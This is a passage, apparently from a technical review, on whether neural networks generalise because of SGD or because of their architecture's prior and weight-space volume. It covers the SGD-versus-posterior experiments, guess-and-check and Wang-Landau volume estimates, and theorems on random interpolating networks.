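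They also predicted which levels of complexity SGD would find, by multiplying each level's prior probability by an estimate of the chance that a function at that level fits the training data. The predictions captured the main trends at both scales. On the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10, test error also rose with the scale of the weights and the depth of the network.

This experiment is better evidence than a correlation because it changed the prior and kept the training method. However, SGD also started from those random weights, and Peleg and Hein's experiments showed that large starting weights can hurt SGD even when they don't affect the posterior. In the Boolean task, the successful predictions suggest that the prior caused most of the difference, since they use no information about how SGD moves. The image networks were too large for such predictions, so it is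 harder to tell how much the prior mattered there.

### How often SGD finds each function

Valle Pérez and colleagues derived a guarantee about generalisation by assuming that SGD samples the zero-error region of weight space close to uniformly. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* tested whether SGD at least produces each function about as often as the posterior does.

In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They trained it a million times from new random weights, with squared error as the loss, and stopped each run after the first epoch that ended with no training errors. They recorded the network's labels on 100 test images and treated each distinct list of labels as a different function, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions. For comparison, they drew a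 million samples from the Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide version of the network.

The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The two methods found 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. For each method, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability. The two methods' probabilities for most of the common functions agreed within a factor of ten, whereas the average function has a probability of only 10⁻³⁰.

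The match was less close in some of their other experiments. The table compares four that used squared error. The film-review network is an LSTM, a type of network that reads text word by word. The radar data are measurements of the upper atmosphere.

| Task | Test error, trained networks | Test error, posterior | Shared functions' part of the trained networks' probability | Shared functions' part of the posterior |
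|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Digits, 20% of training labels random | 13.4% | 5.8% | 24.3% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Radar data | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |

The low overlap for film reviews may be partly due to small samples, since there were only 2,200 training runs. The result with random labels is harder to dismiss. SGD found nearly all the functions that were common in the posterior, but three quarters of its runs ended on other functions, and it made more than twice as many errors. The match also weakened with less data. With 1,000 clean training images, functions from the posterior sample accounted for only about 40% of the probability for Adagrad, a variant of SGD.

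Mingard and colleagues explain this by the size of the volume differences. If one function has vastly more volume than another, it probably also has a larger basin of attraction, so SGD is more likely to reach it. When the differences are smaller, as with noisy labels, other features of the landscape and the optimiser can outweigh them. They compare this with biological evolution, which often finds common structures first, long before it could reach a steady state. The argument is plausible, but they present it as a heuristic.

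### What the optimiser still changes

The posterior does not depend on the training settings, so any effect they have is a departure from it. With Adam and the usual classification loss, the digit network's test error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the largest batches lowered the error to 2.14% and made the common functions about as frequent as with batches of 128. With squared error, by contrast, larger batches generalised better.

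Among variants of SGD with batches of 128, RMSprop had an error of 1.02%, Adadelta 1.23%, Adam 2.20% and Adagrad 2.63%. Adam and Adagrad found functions with very similar frequencies, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs clearly differed.

So the choice of optimiser could more than double the error, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants a good classifier. But all these errors are far below the 50% of random guessing, so the choice matters less for explaining why the network generalises at all. Mingard and colleagues treat these as separate questions, and they are addressing only why the network generalises at all when they conclude that SGD is not the main source of the bias.

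### Agreement on single images

The close match between function probabilities may not require a detailed similarity between SGD and the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so knowing that a network got one image wrong gave little information about whether it got another wrong. In that case, the probability of a whole list of labels is roughly the product of the probabilities for each image.

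Suppose only three of the 100 images are ever difficult, and posterior draws get them wrong 50%, 20% and 10% of the time. There are then eight possible functions. The one with no errors has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the one with all three errors has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. Suppose SGD gets the same images wrong 40%, 25% and 10% of the time. Its probabilities for those two functions are 0.405 and 0.01, and the two learners agree within a factor of 1.5 on all eight. A plot of one learner's probabilities against the other's would have eight points close to the diagonal, but three pairs of error rates would determine all eight.

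The real data look much like this. A small number of images caused most of the errors. For both SGD and the posterior, multiplying the error rates for single images closely reproduced the probabilities of whole functions. SGD and the posterior also had similar error rates on the hardest images, which Mingard and colleagues say helps explain the wider correlation. So agreement on a fairly small number of error rates would be enough to produce most of the match across hundreds of functions.

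A shared prior is one possible explanation for that agreement. Another is that some digits are badly written, so many reasonable classifiers would tend to misclassify them. One could test these explanations by comparing SGD with a good classifier that has a quite different prior. If its error rates on single images matched SGD's equally well, the original agreement would be poor evidence for posterior sampling.

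One comparison in the paper partly serves this purpose. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel model, which describes gradient descent in very wide networks. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the posterior sample. Even with ten million samples, it missed functions that made up about a third of SGD's probability, whereas the posterior sample missed only 2.3%. So the match with the posterior was closer than similar accuracy alone would guarantee. Oddly, though, a model of gradient descent matched SGD less closely than one without training dynamics. Mingard and colleagues suggest that its infinitesimal learning rate may be the reason.

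### Rare functions and the infinite-width approximation

A million runs are too few to measure the probability of rare functions. Mingard and colleagues calculated approximate posterior probabilities for functions with many errors and found that these fell roughly exponentially with the number of errors. They could only conjecture that SGD's probabilities do the same.

SGD and the posterior differ even in the part of the distribution that the experiment measured. About 23,000 of the million SGD runs ended in functions that never appeared among the posterior draws, while only about 400 posterior draws gave functions that SGD never found. This makes ε at least about 0.02 in the earlier bound of δ + ε on SGD's chance of a bad solution. An ε of that size hardly affects a claim about average accuracy, but if a theorem gives some kind of bad solution a posterior probability of one in a million,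 this experiment can't show that SGD finds it nearly as rarely.

The posterior also belonged to an infinitely wide network, and the experiments with the usual classification loss needed a further approximation. For the film reviews, that approximation gave probabilities so low that Mingard and colleagues multiplied them by 115,000 to make them comparable with the trained networks' frequencies. Those experiments are therefore better evidence about the functions' relative probabilities than about their absolute ones.

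To check the main result without these approximations, they returned to the small ReLU network with seven Boolean inputs and drew ten billion random weight settings directly. The frequencies of the resulting functions again correlated with SGD's and were of similar size. With the classification loss, SGD found the most likely function about twice as often as the posterior did. A factor of two is small compared with the range of function probabilities, but it can noticeably change the average error when one function dominates.

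### Whether the result extends to large models

In online discussion of the paper, Mingard considered the evidence fairly conclusive for small and medium tasks, and proposed assuming that the architecture is also the main source of bias in other tasks until there is evidence against it. Mingard also accepted that the method would need major changes before it could test very large models.

Much of the disagreement was about feature learning. Critics pointed out that an infinitely wide network with random weights doesn't learn new internal features when conditioned on data, whereas SGD can learn them even at infinite width if the weights and learning rates are scaled suitably. They expected conditioning and SGD to generalise differently on harder tasks. Mingard replied that features may mainly help a narrow network fit the data at all, and that a wide enough network might generalise equally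 well without them. Mingard called this a conjecture and wanted a rigorous comparison between a finite network sampled at random and the same network trained with SGD.

In the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues give SGD a larger role. They still attribute the basic ability to generalise to simplicity bias, but they write that SGD probably enables feature learning, which may be an important reason why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They also think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias of the untrained network.

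## Experiments that replace SGD with random guessing

Several groups have since tested the volume hypothesis with the comparison that Mingard asked for, in which the same finite network gets its weights either from random sampling or from gradient training. They reached conflicting conclusions. In all the experiments, random networks that fit the training data do much better than chance on new examples. In most of the direct comparisons, gradient training does clearly better still, although its lead depends on details such as the scale of the starting weights.

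### What the volume hypothesis claims

Pakman and colleagues define the volume hypothesis as the claim that, among all weight settings with zero training error, those with low test error take up a large part of the volume. If this is true, guess and check should usually generalise well.

If the typical member of S does better than chance, the architecture contributes something to generalisation. Chiang and colleagues claimed that generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser, which requires the typical member of S to do about as well as the networks that SGD finds. Most of the dispute is about this stronger claim.

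Some researchers use the name for related ideas. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, quote Chiang and colleagues' original wording, "volume disparity of different basins in the loss landscape". Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding generalization through visualization*, had already argued that good minima have larger basins of attraction than bad ones. Unlike the volume of S, the size of a basin of attraction depends on the training method. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, use the name for the hypothesis that training tends to find flat minima because they have large volumes, and that flat minima generalise well. None of the experiments below measures flatness.

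Pakman and colleagues doubt that volume is a basic explanation. They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, and argue that on its own it is either circular or ill-defined. The volume of a set of weights depends only on the network and the prior, but whether those weights generalise well also depends on the test data. In the earlier network with two inputs, good solutions fill 96% of S if the true rule is "at least one input is 1", but only 4% if it is "exactly one input is 1", even though the volume of any given set of weights is the same in both cases. Good solutions have a large volume only when the architecture favours the kind of function that the task requires.

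This is a fair objection to volume as an explanation. But the hypothesis can still be true or false for a particular network and task. We can't determine whether a network's typical solution is as accurate as SGD's on real images just from knowing that the network is biased toward simple functions.

### Guess and check on a few images

*Loss landscape is all you need*, a set of slides by Chiang, Ni and colleagues on the 2023 paper, describes how they tested this. They took two classes at a time from MNIST or CIFAR10 and used 2 to 32 training images. They ran guess and check on a LeNet, an early type of convolutional network, drawing every weight uniformly between −1 and 1.

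The LeNet had more than 10,000 weights, so a few training images barely constrained them. Some settings of the weights fit the training images but misclassified all 10,000 test images. Guess and check could therefore have returned very bad networks, but the networks it found did much better than linear models, and Chiang and colleagues reported that they performed about as well as networks trained with SGD.

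Chiang and colleagues sorted the networks into bins by training loss, after normalising the weights of each layer, and compared SGD with guess and check only within each bin. Among networks that fitted all the training images, those with lower normalised loss generalised better, and guess and check mostly found networks with higher loss. According to the slides, SGD would do much better in a comparison without bins.

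Two methods can be equally accurate within each loss bin and still differ widely overall, if their networks tend to fall in different bins. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that networks in a high-loss bin average 80% test accuracy and networks in a low-loss bin average 95%, whichever method found them. If 90% of guesses fall in the high-loss bin and 90% of SGD's networks fall in the low-loss bin, guess and check averages 81.5% and SGD averages 93.5%, so SGD makes about a third as many errors.

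The volume hypothesis is about all of S, and in this example most of S is in the high-loss bin. If SGD does better because it usually reaches the low-loss bin, that is an important implicit bias of SGD. A tie within the bins would only show that SGD has no further advantage once it reaches that bin.

Guess and check was too slow for larger training sets and more classes, so Chiang and colleagues used two other gradient-free methods. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search looks at random for a better setting near the best one so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD, which is evidence that good generalisation doesn't require gradients. But both methods improve a network step by step, so where they end depends on where they start and which paths lower the loss. They therefore don't sample S in proportion to volume, and Chiang and colleagues accept that these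 experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

### SGD with better starting weights

Peleg and Hein argued that the original comparison had handicapped SGD. They collected 2,000 LeNets from each method that fitted the same 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. SGD ran for 60 passes through the data in batches of two, without data augmentation, weight decay or a learning-rate schedule. Chiang and colleagues had used starting weights between −1 and 1, which stall SGD and lower its accuracy almost to that of guess and check. With standard initialisation, which scales the starting weights according to each layer's size, SGD reached 96.3% test accuracy, while guess and check stayed at about 83%.

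These figures support the weak form of the hypothesis and contradict the strong one. Random guessing between two classes would give an error rate of 50%. A typical interpolating network has an error rate of 17.2%, so the architecture and training images remove about two thirds of the errors without an optimiser. SGD lowers the error rate to 3.7%, removing almost four fifths of the remaining errors.

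The two methods did not tie even when networks were compared within the same loss bin. With standard initialisation, their losses hardly overlapped, which left little basis for comparison. Peleg and Hein therefore also stopped SGD after a single pass, when its losses covered a similar range to those of guess and check. SGD's networks still had better average accuracy than guessed networks in the same bin.

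Peleg and Hein also used guess and check to find networks that fitted the training images, then trained them with SGD. Test accuracy improved in almost every case, and the trained networks were about as good as those trained from an ordinary start. SGD could therefore move from a typical member of S to a better one even when the training error was already zero. Peleg and Hein conclude that solutions as good as SGD's fill only a small part of S.

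### How to normalise the loss

The argument about bins also depends on how one measures the loss. Rescaling the weights of these ReLU networks changes the loss but not the predictions, so the raw loss can't distinguish a network that separates the classes comfortably from one that barely separates them. Researchers want to know the margin, which is the distance between an example and the nearest point where the network's prediction changes.

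Chiang and colleagues divided the network's output by the product of the sizes of its layers, where the size of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Peleg and Hein point out that this makes networks of different widths hard to compare. For example, a layer of four units that copies its inputs has four weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its size is 2. With 100 units its size is 10, although it still only copies. The wider network's output is therefore divided by a larger number, so it needs a larger margin before normalisation to get the same normalised loss.

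Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input, which relates directly to the margin. They could measure this slope only at the training and test images, so their version is also an approximation.

The choice of loss measure reversed one of the findings. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guess and check improves as networks get wider, and Peleg and Hein saw the same improvement when they compared networks with equal loss under the original measure. Under their own measure, the accuracy of guessed networks with equal loss fell as width increased. The average accuracy over all guessed networks, which needs no normalisation, stayed the same. Peleg and Hein base their main conclusions on this average, which is the safest of the three comparisons for testing the volume hypothesis.

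### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein used the same approach to find out which effects of network size come from SGD. An effect that appears with both SGD and guess and check probably comes from the architecture, while one that appears only with SGD comes from its implicit bias. They tested a LeNet, a plain fully connected network and a small residual network on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR10. For each method and training-set size, they collected 100 networks that fit the training data, and they repeated this with four different sets of training images.

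Wider networks generalised better under SGD in every setting. Under guess and check, width made almost no difference, apart from a slight gain for narrow LeNets on CIFAR10. Width also did not change the probability that a random network fitted the training images. So the larger margins and better accuracy of wide networks came from SGD. The narrowest network generalised well when trained on 400 images, so a narrow architecture did not prevent good generalisation. The weights it learned also fitted the smaller training sets, but SGD did not find such weights from those sets alone.

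Adding layers had the opposite effect and made guess and check worse. Random deep networks were also less likely to fit the training images. SGD could compensate for the extra layers on easy pairs, such as zeros and sevens, but on harder pairs it got worse, much as guess and check did. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture, but only for very small training sets, since deep networks do well with plenty of data.

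The volume hypothesis explains the effect of depth better than the effect of width. Madhow and Wang prove an error bound for random interpolating networks that grows with both depth and width. The bound is compatible with the harm from depth, but it is too loose to predict that width makes no difference.

### Estimating volume by molecular simulation

Guess and check finds too few solutions to be useful with more than a few dozen training examples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* by using methods that physicists use to simulate molecules. They treated the network's weights as the positions of atoms and the training loss as energy. The simulation moves the weights and estimates the volume of the settings that have each combination of training loss and test performance. Physicists call the logarithm of this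 volume entropy.

A random network with a given low training loss would most likely have a test accuracy close to the one with the largest volume. Yang and colleagues compared this typical accuracy with that of networks trained by carefully tuned SGD. On MNIST, with 250 training images, the typical network had an accuracy of 0.76 and SGD reached 0.68. They found similar results on other tasks, and in the version published in 2026 they report that high-entropy networks generally outperform conventionally trained ones. This is a stronger claim than the volume hypothesis, because SGD would be doing worse on these tasks than a random choice among low-loss networks.

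The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that it disappeared in one example once the network was wide enough. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding about width. If SGD improves as networks get wider and the typical network does not, any lead the typical network has will shrink. The two papers are harder to reconcile on which method does better overall.

The results may differ partly because the experiments counted different networks as solutions. Peleg and Hein accepted every network with zero training error, however narrowly it got the training images right. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low training loss, which usually requires a classifier to get the images right by a clear margin. Chiang and colleagues had found that guessed networks with lower normalised loss generalise better, so a typical low-loss network may generalise much better than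 a typical member of S. Tuned SGD may also have been a weak baseline for the small networks in these experiments.

### Counting networks with the Wang-Landau method

Pakman and colleagues asked whether the amount of training data could explain the conflict. To measure volume with up to 600 training images, they used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. This makes the number of possible networks finite, so the volume of a set is the fraction of those networks in it. The smallest of their three designs has 75,958 weights and so 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings.

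Let g(A, Q) be the number of networks that get A training images and Q test images right. Guess and check would find a rare combination of A and Q about as often as it occurs, which is practically never. The Wang-Landau method, which Wang and Landau introduced in 2001 for problems in statistical physics, takes a random walk through the networks and steers it away from combinations it has visited often:

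1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every combination of A and Q, and start from some network.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new network's accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Move to the new network with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates. Otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and add one to the count of visits there.
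5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, reset the counts, replace f with its square root and continue. Stop when f is very close to 1.

If the estimates were exactly right, the rule in step 3 would make the walk visit each network with probability proportional to 1/g. A combination with g networks would then have a total weight of g · 1/g = 1, the same as every other combination. Equal visits are therefore a sign that the estimates are right, up to a constant factor.

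Suppose that among networks with no training errors, a million have 70% test accuracy and a thousand have 90%. While the two estimates are equal, the walk spends nearly all its time at 70%. Each visit there multiplies the estimate for 70% by 2.718, which makes the walk more likely to leave 70% and less likely to return. After about seven more visits to 70% than to 90%, the estimates differ by the correct factor of about a thousand, and the walk starts to divide its time equally. Later rounds, with smaller values of f, make the estimates more precise.

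The walk moves in small steps, as pattern search does, but it does not favor better networks. It corrects for how often it visits each combination, so in the long run the result measures volume and does not depend on the starting point.

Pakman and colleagues flipped three to nine weights at a time, tuning the number in each experiment so that the walk accepted about 40% of the moves. They restricted the walk to networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a range of about ten percentage points around the peak. Four or six walks ran in parallel on overlapping parts of this range and sometimes swapped networks. Every step required testing a network on all 10,000 test images, so each walk took about 1.5 million steps an hour. The longest run lasted almost 27 days.

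For each experiment, they report the test accuracy that the most interpolating networks have. The number of networks falls so steeply on either side of this accuracy that a random interpolating network would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it.

### Whether the gap closes with more data

Pakman and colleagues compared this typical accuracy with that of binary networks trained by gradients. Weights that can only be −1 or 1 can't change by small steps, so they used BinaryConnect, which stores a real number for each weight, updates that number with gradients and uses only its sign in the network. They combined BinaryConnect with Adam, using either the full training set (full-batch) or small batches at each step.

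The table gives test accuracy for their smallest design on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. The error ratio, calculated from these accuracies, is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient training.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch | Small batches | Error ratio, full-batch | Error ratio, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
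| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows, and that this reconciles the results of Peleg and Hein with those of Yang and colleagues. The gap in percentage points was smaller at 600 images than at 30 for all three designs, on both datasets and with both kinds of training. For the smallest design on MNIST, it fell from 30.2 to 13.5 points with full-batch training. Most of the fall came between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, the gap grew slightly or moderately in four of the twelve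 comparisons.

However, a gap in percentage points tends to shrink when both methods improve. With 600 MNIST images, random sampling had an error rate of only 25%, so the gap could no longer be 30 points. The ratio of random sampling's error rate to that of full-batch training avoids this problem. Between 30 and 600 images, it rose for all three designs on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, gradient training therefore removed a growing share of the errors that a typical interpolating network would make.

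The MNIST result also depends on batch size. For the smallest design, the ratio rises when random sampling is compared with full-batch training and falls when it is compared with small-batch training. Small-batch training did worse here than full-batch training and varied more from run to run, so the gap may have closed partly because the baseline was weaker. The improvement on Fashion-MNIST raises a similar doubt, because full-batch training of the smallest design reached 76.5% with 300 images and 76.4% with 600. Doubling the data would normally help, so the gap closed between these two sizes only because random sampling improved while gradient training stalled.

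In these experiments, switching from random sampling to gradient training helped more than doubling the training set. In every design and on both datasets, gradient training with 300 images, whether full-batch or in small batches, did better than random sampling with 600.

Pakman and colleagues also found that the peak in the number of networks became narrower as the number of training images increased, so the accuracy of a random interpolating network became more predictable. Solutions as good as those from gradient training do not necessarily become more common, however. If the curve is roughly bell-shaped near its peak, the logarithm of a solution's rarity grows with the square of its distance from the peak, measured in peak widths. If the gap between typical accuracy and SGD's halves, and the peak's width also halves, solutions as good as SGD's are just as rare as before.

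The results on width also conflicted with Peleg and Hein's. Random sampling was about one to two and a half points more accurate in the wider design than in the smallest one in five of the six comparisons, and tied in the sixth. Pakman and colleagues think such differences come from the particular networks and datasets. The differences don't affect the main comparison much, since gradient training still led by at least ten points in the wider design.

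### What remains untested

The amount of data can't fully explain the conflict with Yang and colleagues. Their training sets included one of 250 MNIST images and one of 40 points from a spiral pattern, both within the range of 30 to 600 that Pakman and colleagues studied. With 300 MNIST images, Pakman and colleagues found typical networks between 6.5 and 16.6 points behind gradient training, whereas Yang and colleagues found them 8 points ahead with 250. The experiments also differ in weight type, network width, the definition of a solution and the gradient training used for comparison. A decisive test would change one of these at a time, for example by applying both definitions of a solution to the same networks.

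Experiments with binary weights leave out some of what makes SGD effective. Peleg and Hein found that SGD's advantage over guessing depended heavily on the scale of the starting weights, and a network whose weights are all −1 or 1 has no scale to vary. Such a network also can't weaken a connection or switch it off. Pakman and colleagues chose these networks because they are easy to count, but caution that ordinary networks may behave differently.

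They also tried only one gradient method, at one learning rate, 0.0001. A better-tuned method might have widened the gap, and the stalled results on Fashion-MNIST suggest there was room for improvement. Yang and colleagues did tune SGD, but it reached only 68% on MNIST with 250 images, while gradient training of binary networks averaged between 77% and 84% with 300. The networks differ, so this doesn't prove that their SGD was poorly trained, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment with a network on which SGD does well.

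The full MNIST training set has 60,000 images, a hundred times as many as the largest set in Pakman and colleagues' experiments. If the gap in percentage points keeps shrinking at that scale, typical networks may end up nearly as accurate as trained ones but still make twice as many errors, as they would with 98% accuracy against 99%.

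## Theorems about guessing weights until the data fit

The experiments on random sampling used at most 600 training images, but proofs can cover training sets of any size. Several theorems show that guess and check generalises well if a random network has a large enough chance of computing the target function. In one family of models, though, guess and check provably learns nothing about the unseen part of the problem as the network gets wider.

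### The basic guarantee

In this section, p is the probability that a network drawn from the prior computes the target function exactly. Such a network fits every training set whose labels come from the target, so the volume of the interpolating solutions is at least p.

Now take a network with true error e, meaning that it mislabels a fraction e of all inputs. It gets one random training example right with probability 1 − e, and n independent examples right with probability (1 − e)^n, which is at most exp(−en). Averaged over possible training sets, the networks that have error e or more and still pass the test therefore have a volume of at most exp(−en). The networks that compute the target always pass, and they have volume p. So the expected odds that guess and check keeps a bad network are at most

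exp(−en) / p.

Suppose p is 10⁻³⁰ and we call a network bad if its error is 1% or more. With 10,000 examples, exp(−100) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the odds of getting a bad network are at most about 4 in 10¹⁴. With 3,000 examples, the bound is about 10¹⁷, which is too large to be useful. The bound reaches 1 at around 6,900 examples, where en equals ln(1/p), and every 230 further examples make it ten times smaller.

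The number of examples the guarantee requires depends on p only through its logarithm. If p were 10⁻⁶⁰ instead of 10⁻³⁰, guessing would take 10³⁰ times as long, but the guarantee would require only twice as much data. Guessing may still work well with fewer examples than that, because the proof can be very pessimistic. It counts the whole prior as bad and assumes that every bad network has the lowest error that counts as bad.

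Buzaglo and colleagues prove a similar guarantee with looser constants. For 10,000 examples, their formula gives a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. They also cover the case where even the best available network makes some training errors. Guess and check can then accept any network below an error threshold, but the number of examples needed grows with 1/e² instead of 1/e.

### Why a small teacher is enough

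The guarantee is only useful if p is not too small, even for a network with a million random weights. Buzaglo and colleagues bound p from below by assuming that some narrow network, the teacher, computes the target. Guess and check draws random weights for the student, a wider network of the same depth. Each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, one of which is zero.

The student computes the target if a few of its units copy the teacher's units and give zero weight to the student's other units. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any values. Suppose there are 100 inputs, one output and two hidden layers, each with 10 units in the teacher and 1,000 in the student. The student has about 1.1 million weights, including the constant terms.

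- In the first hidden layer, 10 units must copy the teacher's 100 incoming weights and constant term, which fixes 1,010 numbers.
- In the second, each of the 10 copying units has 1,000 incoming weights. Ten must match the teacher and 990 must be zero. With the constant terms, this fixes 10,010 numbers.
- The output unit has 1,000 incoming weights and a constant term, which fixes 1,001 numbers.

Altogether, 12,021 numbers must be right, so p is at least Q⁻¹²⁰²¹. With Q = 4 and an error of 5%, the guarantee needs about 333,000 examples. If all the student's weights had to be right, it would need about 31 million.

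The bound improves if every unit also has a random scale that multiplies its incoming signal. A scale and constant term of zero switch a unit off, so nothing that receives its output needs to ignore it. Then

ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q · Σ (d*ₗ d*ₗ₋₁ + 2dₗ),

where the sum runs over the layers, and d*ₗ and dₗ are the widths of layer l in the teacher and the student. The teacher's widths multiply each other, but the student's are only added. In the example, 5,112 numbers must now be right, and the guarantee starts at about 142,000 examples. Doubling the student's hidden layers almost quadruples its weights but raises the requirement by only 78%.

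Nobody knows whether real tasks have such small teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would explain the 30% error of a standard 18-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, only if some network with an eighth as many channels per layer, and about 241,000 weights, could compute the labels perfectly. A network of that size can represent complicated functions, but they point out that ordinary training might not find such a network even if it existed.

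The guarantee also depends on how weights describe functions. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with random strings of bits, read as programs that stop at the first "END". A short program is more likely than a long one because the bits after "END" can take any value. If one instead draws uniformly from a list of complete programs, they are all equally likely.

For linear networks, *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) gives a limit on the number of examples that random interpolating networks need to generalize without error. In a test of three small students with the same teacher, the limit was 22 examples for each student. Linear functions are an easy case because enough independent examples determine them.

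### Random formulas

The same reasoning works for learners that are not neural networks. *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Berchenko, 2024) applies it to random Boolean formulas, which are trees with AND or OR at every branching point and an input variable or its negation at every end. If the smallest tree that computes the target has L branching points, a large random tree over v variables computes it with probability at least ¼ · (1/8v)^L. This bound doesn't get worse as the random trees grow.

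By contrast, a function guessed from a uniform distribution over functions that fits the examples seen so far is right on the rest only by chance. Berchenko argues that in practice people build random functions from parts, which favours simple ones, instead of drawing them uniformly.

Berchenko estimates that, with a million black-and-white training images of 784 pixels each, guessing avoids overfitting if a formula with on the order of 350,000 gates can compute the target. This estimate leaves out a constant factor that matters in practice. Each gate adds ln(8 × 784), or about 8.7, to ln(1/p), so the basic guarantee covers targets of up to about 79,000 gates for better-than-chance accuracy and about 1,100 gates for 99% accuracy.

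Berchenko concludes that simplicity bias and good generalisation do not depend on the optimizer. The theorem doesn't establish this, since it covers only guessing. For wide networks, the argument relies on gradient descent and guessing both producing Gaussian processes that pass through the training data, but Lee and colleagues' results show that these processes generally differ.

### Wrong labels

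If some training labels are wrong, a network that computes the same function as the teacher no longer fits the data. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) constructs a network that does. One part copies the teacher, another memorises which training labels are wrong, and the last layers reverse the teacher's output on those examples.

If a fraction r of the labels is wrong, memorizing which ones takes about H = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) bits per example, or 0.47 bits when r is 10%. The volume of the interpolating solutions then shrinks roughly as 2^(−Hn). Substituting this for p in the basic bound gives (1 − e)^n · 2^(Hn), which falls with more data only if e is greater than 1 − 2^(−H), or 28% when r is 10%. This calculation is rough because the wrong labels aren't known before seeing the data, but Harel and colleagues prove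 the same limit for any pattern of wrong labels.

A sharper result holds when the label errors are independent of the inputs. The test error then approaches 2r(1 − r) if the test labels are as noisy as the training labels. For r = 10%, the error is 18% on these noisy test labels and 10% on clean ones. A random interpolating network therefore makes mistakes about as often as the people who labelled its training data, which is far better than chance but worse than a learner that ignores the noise.

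The extra terms in this result grow with the number of units in the student, not the number of weights, because a scale of zero switches off a whole unit. But the result requires binary inputs and weights, at least 16 layers, and a width that grows faster than n^(3/4), which is 1,000 for n = 10,000 examples.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander and colleagues study a simpler model, where they can prove that guessing succeeds in some cases and fails in others. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The learner represents the matrix as a product of several weight matrices, possibly with an activation function between them. The depth is the number of weight matrices, and the width is the size of the inner dimensions.

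For example, suppose the true matrix is 2 × 2 with every entry equal to 2, and the measurements reveal all entries except the last. Any number in the last place fits the data, but only 2 gives a matrix of rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other. A learner that favours low rank will therefore fill in the last entry correctly.

In a product of two random matrices with inner width k, each entry is a sum of k random terms:

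Wᵢⱼ = (u₁v₁ + … + uₖvₖ) / √k.

Here the u's come from row i of the left factor and the v's from column j of the right one. If k is 1, the product has rank one and three entries determine the fourth. As k grows, the central limit theorem makes the entries jointly normal. Two entries in the same row share their u's, but their v's have independent random signs, so their covariance is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so in the limit the three known entries give no information about the fourth. Guess and check can then only return a random number for the fourth entry, with the same distribution as before fitting the data.

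The theorem covers any fixed depth and any antisymmetric activation function, such as tanh. As the width grows, the probability of a low error in the unmeasured directions approaches the probability for a single random draw that ignores the data. With a normal prior, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

This does not contradict the guarantees for wide students. In Buzaglo and colleagues' bound, p still falls as the student gets wider, so a fixed number of examples is eventually too few. Alexander and colleagues increase the width while keeping the number of measurements fixed and smaller than the number of entries. They also count errors only in unmeasured directions, though fitting the data would still help on a new input that overlaps with the training inputs. And they fix the tolerance for training errors before increasing the width, so the theorem leaves open whether a stricter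 tolerance at each width would make guessing work.

Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random square matrices stretches one direction much more than any other. If each factor halved the second-largest stretch relative to the largest, ten factors would reduce it to about a thousandth, and the product would be nearly rank one. The theorem also assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every matrix of rank two or less. The difference between two rank-one matrices has rank at most two, so a rank-one guess that gives nearly the same measurements as the true matrix must be close to it everywhere. The probability that guess and check fails to find such a solution shrinks at least as fast as one over the depth.

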